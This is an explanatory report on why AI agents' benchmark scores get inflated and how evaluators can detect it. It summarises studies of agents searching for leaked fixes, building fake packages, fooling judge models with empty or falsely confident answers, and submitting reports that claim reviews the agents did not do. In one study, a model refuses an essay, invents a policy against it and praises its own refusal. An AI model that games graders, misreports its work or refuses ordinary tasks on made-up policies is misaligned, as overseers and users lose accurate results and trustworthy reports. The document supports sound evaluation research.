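Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking emerges in frontier models "without overfitting". On this view, an agent looks for any way to reach its goal, including loopholes. Their audit shows that a capable agent can find loopholes it has not been shown. But they asked the agent to look for loopholes, so the audit can't show why other agents cheat without being asked.

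In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, after removing later changes from each project's history and blocking the internet. The agents could read the code but had to propose a fix without editing anything. Nearly every model still searched for the official fix, in the project's history and elsewhere on the computer. The models rarely did this on easier tasks. Gui argues that agents learn this behaviour in training environments that leak answers.

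An agent can't know that a search will fail until it has tried, so searching where there is nothing to find isn't necessarily a habit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a whole project and might have left the fix inside. It tried one place after another, then gave up and wrote its own plan. This is much more flexible than repeating an old tool name after an error message. Gui also counts as cheating some steps that programmers take for ordinary reasons, such as looking through installed software libraries.

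Models behave differently in the same harness, which is better evidence for learning. Claude Opus 4.8 made no suspicious searches in Gui's tests, apart from one that Gui considers normal for the task. Gui concludes that Anthropic has fixed the cheating that users had reported in earlier Claude models. But Opus 4.8's good behaviour evidently did not carry over to Cursor's audit, where it had web access, could edit the code and retrieved many fixes.

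*Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied existing solutions both during training and when tested on SWE-bench Verified. Training that rewards copying should make it more common, but the models may have started copying before they were rewarded for it.

When Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, some agents made fake versions of software packages they needed but could not download. The fakes passed in the agent's own environment but failed when the researchers tested the submitted code on a clean machine. This looks more like improvisation than a memorised response to one benchmark, though the agents may have met similar restrictions in training.

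Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. Jain reports more attempts to cheat when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, and Gui cites audits in which agents cheated less when the prompt named the forbidden sources. If cheating were a fixed habit, it should respond less to such instructions.

The two explanations are compatible. Training may teach an agent that looking for an existing answer pays off, and the agent may then work out for itself where to look. An experiment could show how much each contributes. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the answers within reach and one without, and then test both copies in new environments:

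| Explanation | Same kind of leak as in training | New kind of leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | Only the copy trained with leaks exploits it | Neither copy exploits it | The copy trained with leaks tries the old method |
| General habit | The copy trained with leaks exploits it more | The copy trained with leaks exploits it more | The copy trained with leaks searches more |
| Fresh problem-solving | Both exploit it equally | Both exploit it equally | Both search equally |

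A habit of exploiting one familiar leak would be the clearest case of overfitting, and closing that leak would remove the benefit. An agent that has a general habit of looking for leaks, or that works out an exploit on the spot, could get inflated scores even on a benchmark it has never seen. The experiment would have to start from a model that had not already practised with leaked answers, and for most commercial models only the developer can check whether that is the case.

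## How do agents come to suit the tastes of a judge model?

An agent comes to suit a judge model's tastes when developers train it on the judge's verdicts or use those verdicts to choose between versions of it. Developers rely on judge models for work that a program can't easily check, such as medical advice or a code review. If the judge gives too much credit for something, such as a confident tone, both training and selection favor versions of the agent that supply it.

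### What the judge has to go on

A judge model's prompt contains the task, the agent's work and instructions for grading. The rest depends on the set-up:

| Set-up | What else the judge receives | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | Nothing | Whether the answer is correct |
| Reference answer | A correct answer for comparison | Whether the two answers match |
| Rubric | A list of criteria | Which criteria the work meets |
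| Action log | The agent's actions, their results and often its stated reasoning | Whether the agent succeeded |

With a rubric, each criterion k usually has a weight w_k. If s_k is 1 when the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise, the score is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for clear language. An answer that names the cause in clear language but doesn't say when to see a doctor scores 7 out of 10. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a grading prompt that instructs the judge to explain every decision and to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it is missing.

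### How selection and training reward a preference

In an invented example, agent E completes 60 of 100 tasks and reports its failures plainly. Agent F completes 50 and always sounds sure of success. The judge passes all completed work, but it also passes 10% of failures with a plain report and 50% of failures with a confident one. The expected scores are

- for E, 60 + 4 = 64
- for F, 50 + 25 = 75

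A developer who picks the agent with the higher score gets the worse one. Testing the agents on new tasks with the same judge would not reveal the mistake, because F's advantage comes from the judge and not from luck with particular tasks.

Training can create an agent like F. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and the judge scores them all. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

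A = (R − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. A wrong answer that fools the judge therefore has the most influence on hard questions, where few other answers pass.

### Length, position, tone and familiarity

A preference for long answers can come from the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they didn't. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale and conciseness fell by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something,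 and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

A judge's choice between two pieces of work can also depend on which one it reads first. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model predicted which of two plans would score higher in a simulation. It was right 66.0% of the time when the better plan came first and 41.5% when it came second.

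Confident wording has a smaller effect. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only the style of an agent's stated reasoning, for example by making it more confident, raised the share of failed runs that judges accepted by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Judges also favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that later research linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge, as well as to which model family wrote it. Its review does not give the size of the effect. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the judges Kimi and Opus could find rubrics that favoured human papers over those by the model Muse Spark 1.1, but Muse Spark struggled to. That fits a preference for its own writing, though the judges also differed in capability.

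### Answers with nothing in them

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every request. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark scored by a judge model, even after a correction for answer length. The researchers crafted the reply without using the benchmark's questions.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness by accident. While they were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

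They then gave judges ten empty answers to questions from five collections, mostly of mathematics problems. The answers included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. Every judge received the correct answer for comparison. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted the empty answers, and how well they agreed with people on ordinary answers. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

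| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than a smaller model from the same family did, but it accepted five times as many answers with no content, such as the single word "Solution". Agreement tests usually miss this weakness because they contain few such answers. If one answer in 1,000 is just "Solution", a judge that always accepts it loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. But a model trained against that judge can learn to give that answer most of the time.

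Whether a model finds such a weakness depends on what it already tends to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, taught a small model to give empty answers occasionally, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. For each empty answer, they had calculated in advance how many rewards it should earn per training step:

exposure = number of answers × share with this text × share of those accepted

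With 256 answers per step, a text that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about 1.2. In the main experiment, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. It began with the text that had the highest exposure in all 12, and with the text that had the highest pass rate in only six.

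The exploitation occurred only on hard problems. It also depended on the planted answers, since the model almost never wrote such answers on its own, and runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

### The same actions with different reasoning

Agents give a judge more to read than a final answer, and some of it may be false. *Gaming the Judge* tested nine judges on 800 runs by web agents. The judges received each agent's actions, stated reasoning and screenshots of the web pages. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite only the reasoning. It changed just the style in some versions, and in others it invented progress, blamed the website or redefined the task.

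In one run, an agent had to book a hot spring package starting on 30 March, but clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly marked this as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include claims that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed this, the judge changed its verdict to success, even though the log still contained the click on 31 March.

Invented progress had the largest effect. It nearly doubled GPT-4o's false positive rate, the share of failed runs it accepted, from about 29% to 56%, a rise of 27.3 points. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is also a relative increase, not a rise of 90 percentage points. Relative figures can make a small change look large. For example, o4-mini's rate rose by 117%, but only from about 6% to 14%.

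Misread screenshots explain only part of the problem. When GPT-4o received written descriptions of the pages instead, made-up claims of progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 percentage points.

The researchers wrote the false reasoning themselves, so their results do not show that agents learn to produce it. But developers already use judges' verdicts to train web agents, and this training could reward false reasoning that persuades the judge.

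### When the judge's score and real quality diverge

Mathematics problems make it possible to compare a judge's opinion with the truth. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school problems with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps:

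| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key, no judge | – | 61% → 65% |

The last row is a control. On a larger set of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the model could learn from this training method when the reward was correct. An even smaller model showed no measurable gain from the answer key, but its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% when it was trained with the smallest of its judges, OLMo-2-1B.

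The answers that fooled these judges often looked like good work. One problem asked for the total number of pictures three people had drawn. The model correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but it added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the answer.

The same divergence appears on tasks without an answer key. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

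A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone wouldn't explain why Claude's scores fell while the other judge's rose. But Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, and no human graders checked them.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that a model's training judge newly marked as met as training progressed. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes early in training and 65% later on. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, even though the grading prompt explicitly forbade this.

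A model can also adapt to one set of criteria at the expense of another. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, training on one set of writing rubrics lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on a second set from 10.4 to 7.0. A further round of training restored the score.

Most of these experiments trained models to write single answers, not to carry out long tasks with tools. An agent trained against a judge has the same incentive, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

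### A trick that fools several judges

A rising score from a second judge does not prove that the work has improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against small judges, then scored the trained models with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges gave a score directly, their scores diverged from gpt-oss-120b's, as usual. When they reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, so the models appeared to have improved.

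The researchers found a trick when they read Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Asked for an essay about habits, the model refused, wrote a marker suggesting its answer had ended, and then praised its own refusal. It also invented a policy that banned this kind of essay. The researchers changed the grading prompt to warn against the trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have shared its weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing tasks of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored the model at 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

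### Final reports that overstate the work

A judge that reads only an agent's final report cannot tell whether the agent did the work it describes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such reports mislead. In each of the five tasks in its test, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files, for example to find security faults in a billing service. All the files fit into the model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review.

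A program went through the logs of 1,140 runs by 12 models. It counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line found only in that file. A judge model then compared each report with this record:

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| It left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
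| It left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

In about two thirds of runs, the agent did not open every file, and 80.4% of those runs produced a misleading report. Even if every agent that opened all the files had claimed a full review, fewer than half of such claims would have been true. Agents that made false claims missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

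These rates come from demanding tasks with large collections of files, which the researchers used because simpler ones did not reliably lead to false claims. A study of 8,600 real programming sessions, *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in only around 2%. That figure leaves out milder cases, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rates.

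Real cases can be hard to spot from an agent's report. In one example from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and said it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the change the user had requested was still missing.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders used in training may reward reports that look successful, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then have given them no reason to distinguish doing a task from claiming to have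 done it.

### How far the fixes hold

The main defence of judge models is that they are cheap and usually agree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three strong judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Human graders are also fallible. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without a matching gain in correctness.

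Judges that usually agree with each other may agree less with humans on difficult cases. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges looking for reward hacking agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label on only 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases. A judge may also rank work correctly but exaggerate the differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater largely agreed on which code was better, but the judge reported a gap in quality 2.8 times as large. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, so it doesn't show which of them was wrong.

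Stronger judges reduce the problem but cost more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for occasional checks. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three reference judges rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. But a judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

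Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each and labelled it wrong. After training on these and 160,000 ordinary examples, their 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of empty answers on average, and its agreement with people was 0.90. This is a strong result for empty answers, but it doesn't show that the judge would catch a wrong sum in a fluent solution.

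Tuning a judge to match human scores can go wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to people's. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected this version as the best.

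Longer reasoning and repeated votes have mixed effects. Together they lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance from 87.6% to zero on school problems. On more general questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often cannot grade those without the question.

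Changing the criteria during training slows the divergence. Yang and colleagues ignored a random part of each rubric at every step. When they left out about half of the criteria, Claude's average score on science questions late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% when they used the full rubric, but it still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

Access to action logs helps only if the judge checks the agent's claims against them. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* were given the agents' actions but still accepted the invented progress. With a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning, GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by 18 percentage points instead of 27. But strong warnings, or hiding the reasoning, also lowered the share of real successes that the judges recognised, by 10 to 20 points.

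A program can check some claims without a judge's opinion, as OverclaimBench's did by counting the files agents opened. Wahi recommends that a failed check always overrule a judge's approval. But a check can miss what it doesn't measure. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

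## How can you tell whether an agent's score is inflated?

No single check can tell whether an agent's score is inflated, because each cause of inflation leaves different signs. It makes sense to inspect the test itself first, since a faulty grader can spoil every later result:

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | A test that doesn't fit the decision | Faults in the test | A little planning |
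| 2. Audit the tasks and grader | Impossible tasks, wrong answer keys, exploitable checks | Memorised answers | Experts' time |
| 3. Read the logs | Copied answers, exploits, crashes | Memory the agent doesn't mention | Fees for a judge model and manual checks |
| 4. Repeat the unchanged test | Random variation | Anything that recurs in every run | A full test for each repeat |
| 5. Run equivalent altered versions | Reliance on names, wording or formats | Knowledge that survives the change | Writing and checking the changes |
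| 6. Run new or private tasks | Memorised tasks, tuning to the old tasks | Habits that suit both sets | Writing tasks and testing control models |
| 7. Grade a sample by a second method | Mistakes by the first grader | Mistakes both methods share | Mostly human labour |

### What is the score supposed to show?

A score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified could support a claim that an agent beats a rival, or that it will fix 70% of the bugs in a company's own software. The second claim needs much more evidence. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees this score in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the agent. A small trial on the company's own bugs would help that director more than a precise ranking of agents on public ones.

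The claim should also include which harness was used. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models did better in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in a plain command-line harness, with gaps ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

The number of tasks a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that comparing two agents on separate sets of 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Giving both agents the same tasks usually makes it possible to detect smaller differences.

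### Auditing the tasks and grader

Auditors can begin with two quick tests of the grader. The official solutions should all pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires work. The second test would have exposed τ-bench's flaw before anyone published a score. Auditors can then run an automated search for exploits, such as BenchJack's.

Checking every task takes far longer, and auditors can disagree. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, while Dan and colleagues found flawed tests in 19%. The LessWrong forum post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

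These audits used different methods and definitions, so their figures needn't match. Publishing a verdict on each task would let others see where the auditors disagree. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its SWE-bench audits without these verdicts.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs revealed

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on many benchmarks with shared software and publishes the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

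The researchers used language models to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, then checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the official answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

The researchers also searched logs from τ-bench's airline tasks. They found that an agent supplied with the benchmark had real test tasks among its prompt examples, and withdrew its results after paying for the runs. Other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would harm a real customer much more than a refusal, though both may score zero.

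Logs can also show that a score is too low. In roughly 40% of failed runs on the first three benchmarks, the agent hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. The agent might have failed anyway, so these runs need a closer look. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the case of CORE-Bench, one of the science benchmarks, where an overly strict grader lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

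How many logs to read depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases are enough to prove that an agent sometimes deletes databases. To estimate how much copying answers inflates a score, evaluators need to count the cases across all runs, or at least a random sample, and rerun the agent without access to the answers.

### Half of one agent's runs went ungraded

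HAL's results contained errors that its researchers had missed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined 41 of the 50 airline tasks. HAL had tested each of nine models in two harnesses, one designed for this benchmark and a general one called Generalist. The models scored 13 points lower in Generalist, which suggested that using a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

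The benchmark grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation, so the software recorded the run as a failure. The grader had checked only 51% of Generalist's runs and 98% of the other harness's. When Liu graded the ungraded runs by the same rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap between the harnesses disappeared.

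Most of that gain came from tasks where the correct solution only reads the database. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks too, so the corrected score is still unreliable. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. That smaller rise is more convincing because the agent had made the required change in all 23 runs that changed from fail to pass.

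The logs were also misleading. The grader carries out the official solution to work out the correct final state, and the software had saved these steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 airline logs. In 58 of those logs, the agent had called no tools, but the complete official solution appeared. Anyone who reads logs therefore needs to check which program wrote each entry.

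HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks, though the archived scores have not changed. Liu recommends publishing every score with the share of runs that the grader checked, and a figure of 51% would have made this problem obvious.

### How much do repeats help?

Repeating a test shows how much luck affects an agent's score on those tasks. SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that regularly collects new programming tasks from GitHub, gives each agent five attempts at every task. In its February 2026 edition, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 65.3% on 57 tasks. It solved 34 tasks every time and 40 at least once, so its results varied on only six.

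SWE-rebench gives this score a standard error of 0.66 points, which reflects only the variation between runs. The choice of tasks adds much more uncertainty. If the 57 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is about

√(0.653 × 0.347 / 57) = 6.3 points

More repeats would barely reduce this figure. Adding tasks to SWE-rebench would do more to improve the estimate of how well Opus 4.6 fixes bugs in general.

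Repeats are more useful when results vary a lot, as long as testers report the average and not just the best run. Senior SWE-Bench, another programming benchmark, now runs each model three times and reports both how many tasks the model solves at least once and how many it solves every time (Ehrenberg, 2026). It also uses a panel of judge models to make the grading less variable. Three models tie for first place with an average of 34.7%.

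### Is a six-point drop real?

Suppose testers run an agent on 200 tasks, then rename its tools and run it on the same tasks again. It solves 120 tasks before the change and 108 after it, a drop from 60% to 54%:

| | Succeeds after the change | Fails after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds before | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Fails before | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 48 tasks whose results changed. If the new names made no difference, about as many tasks should flip to success as to failure. The test compares the two numbers:

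(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144/48 = 3.0

A value of 3.0 corresponds to p ≈ 0.08, which means that if the renaming had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. An exact version of the test, which is safer for small numbers, gives about 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 13 points. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the agent relies on the old names. It also doesn't show that renaming is harmless.

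With more tasks flipping at the same rates, the statistic would grow in proportion to the number of tasks and reach 3.84, the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), at 256 tasks. But a test with 256 tasks would miss a true six-point drop about half the time. Detecting one with 80% probability would take about 520 tasks.

Repeated runs would help separate the effect of renaming from ordinary variation. If rerunning the original version changes the results of 20% of the tasks, about 40 tasks would have flipped even without the new names. Running each version five times and comparing the average success on each task would cut the standard error of the drop from 3.4 to about 2.0 points, but would take 2,000 runs instead of 400. Testing 520 tasks once in each version would give similar precision with only 1,040 runs, but someone would have to write the extra 320 tasks.

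Even a statistically significant drop in score can come from a badly designed change, so testers should check that the official solutions still pass and that control agents' scores fall only slightly. If the control scores hold steady, a measure such as Interface Reliance can help show whether the agent prefers the old names.

### Are the new tasks just harder?

New tasks can expose memorised answers that renaming leaves intact, as well as luck in choosing the best version of an agent.

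An agent may score lower on new tasks than on an old benchmark only because the new tasks are harder. A control model that has never seen either set can help distinguish this from an inflated score. Suppose the agent scores 70% on the old benchmark and 55% on the new tasks, while the control scores 50% and 45%. The new tasks seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves about 10 points of the agent's 15-point drop unexplained.

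The estimate is most reliable if the control is about as capable as the agent. A very weak model might fail nearly everything on both sets, and a very strong one might pass nearly everything, so neither would reveal much about difficulty. There are three main kinds of control:

- **The same model without training on the benchmark.** This is the closest match, but usually only the developer has access to it.
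- **An older model.** It must be older than the tasks and their solutions, not just the benchmark. The fixes in SWE-bench were public before anyone assembled them into a test.
- **People.** They can attempt both sets or estimate how long the tasks would take, though some tasks that are easy for people are hard for agents.

Human estimates of how long a task will take track its difficulty for agents on SWE-bench Verified. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' analysis, the top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and engineers had estimated that 49% of these would take less than 15 minutes. Only 14% of the 51 tasks that none of the agents solved had such a short estimate. Testers could use similar estimates to match new tasks to old ones in difficulty.

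Comparing older and newer tasks within a benchmark is less reliable. Liu, Liu and colleagues found no sign that the top ten agents did better on older SWE-bench Verified tasks. But even the newest tasks were public before developers built the agents, so memorised answers could have raised scores on both old and new tasks.

Running a few reference agents on both old and new tasks can also keep scores comparable over time. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) divided ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests, into an "old" half and a harder "new" half. Running three reference agents on both halves linked the scores almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, to within 1 to 3 points. This method requires reference agents that have not overfitted to the old tasks, because inflated scores on those tasks would make the new ones look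 harder than they are.

### Refreshed or private tasks?

Benchmark designers can supply unseen tasks by replacing them regularly or by keeping them secret. Each approach has weaknesses:

| | Regularly refreshed, public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Good at first, but each batch ages once it is public | Good while the tasks stay secret |
| Comparability over time | Weak, because the tasks change | Good if the tasks, grader and harness stay the same |
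| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can inspect the tasks | Outsiders have to trust the owner or an auditor |
| Leakage through repeated use | Limited if new batches arrive often | Grows as developers see more scores |

SWE-rebench shows why scores on refreshed tests are hard to compare. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% in January 2026 and 58.5% in February. Besides changing the tasks, the team had removed worked examples from the prompt and lifted a limit of 80 steps. For some tasks, it had also begun to give agents the names of functions that the tests call, so that valid solutions would not fail for using other names. These changes to the method were sensible, but nobody can tell from the two scores how much they and the new tasks each contributed to the increase.

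The changes also affected the ranking. Kimi K2 Thinking was 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 in January and 1 point behind it in February. Running a few models on the January tasks with the February method would have separated the effect of the new method from that of the new tasks.

Refreshed tasks may not be new to every model on the leaderboard. SWE-rebench puts a warning on results that include tasks older than the model. GPT-5.4's score of 62.8% on the February tasks needs a warning under that rule, because this version of the model dates from 5 March. The rule is cautious, since developers normally stop collecting training data some time before a release.

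Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies. In September 2026, the best of eight combinations of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored 38.8%. This is far below the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, but without a control, the gap doesn't show how inflated those scores are. The benchmark also has only ten tasks. Each combination attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs in total, but the choice of tasks could still give the top score a standard error of up to 15 points.

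Private tasks can leak without anyone publishing them. A tester who runs a closed model over the internet sends the tasks to the model's developer, who could keep them. Developers can also overfit to a hidden test by repeatedly tuning their agents to raise their scores on it, so the test's owner may need to limit submissions and hold back some tasks for occasional use. Publishing the rules, the grading method and a few retired tasks would allow some outside scrutiny without revealing the tasks still in use.

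### What happens when someone grades the answers again?

A second grader can check a random sample of both passes and failures. Suppose an agent passes 350 of 500 tasks, and experts recheck 50 passes and 50 failures. They reject 8 of the passes (16%) and accept 3 of the failures (6%). The corrected score is

(350 × 0.84 + 150 × 0.06) / 500 = 60.6%

A sample of 100 manual reviews is enough to indicate that the original score of 70% was too high, even though its small size gives the corrected score a standard error of nearly 4 points.

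The second method may also apply a different standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. This matters to a company that wants code it can use straight away. Some of the rejected solutions may work but be hard to read or maintain, so the finding doesn't mean half of the passes were wrong.

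In November 2026, Dong and colleagues re-scored the top 30 agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using stricter tests that other researchers had written. The top ten had official scores of 76% to 80%. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. This share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and chance alone doesn't explain the differences. Agents next to each other on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is smaller than the errors in the tests.

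Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 untied pairs of agents that were next to each other in the ranking. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the new order of neighbouring agents is no more trustworthy than the old one. The stricter tests were more useful for detecting larger differences between agents. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterwards the leading group had only five.

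The study treats the stricter tests as correct. OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject valid solutions, so the true share of bad passes could be below 17.7%.

Even with better tests, the top agents would be hard to rank. Liu, Liu and colleagues applied the exact McNemar's test to the official scores of the top 30 and found no significant difference between any two agents ranked next to each other. They estimate that telling a typical pair near the top apart would take about 26,000 similar tasks. On the original benchmark's 2,294 tasks, where agents' abilities varied more, McNemar's test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

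The official leaderboard lags behind current models. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which uses one harness for every model, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in September 2026 with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked second with 96.4%, a difference of three tasks out of 500.

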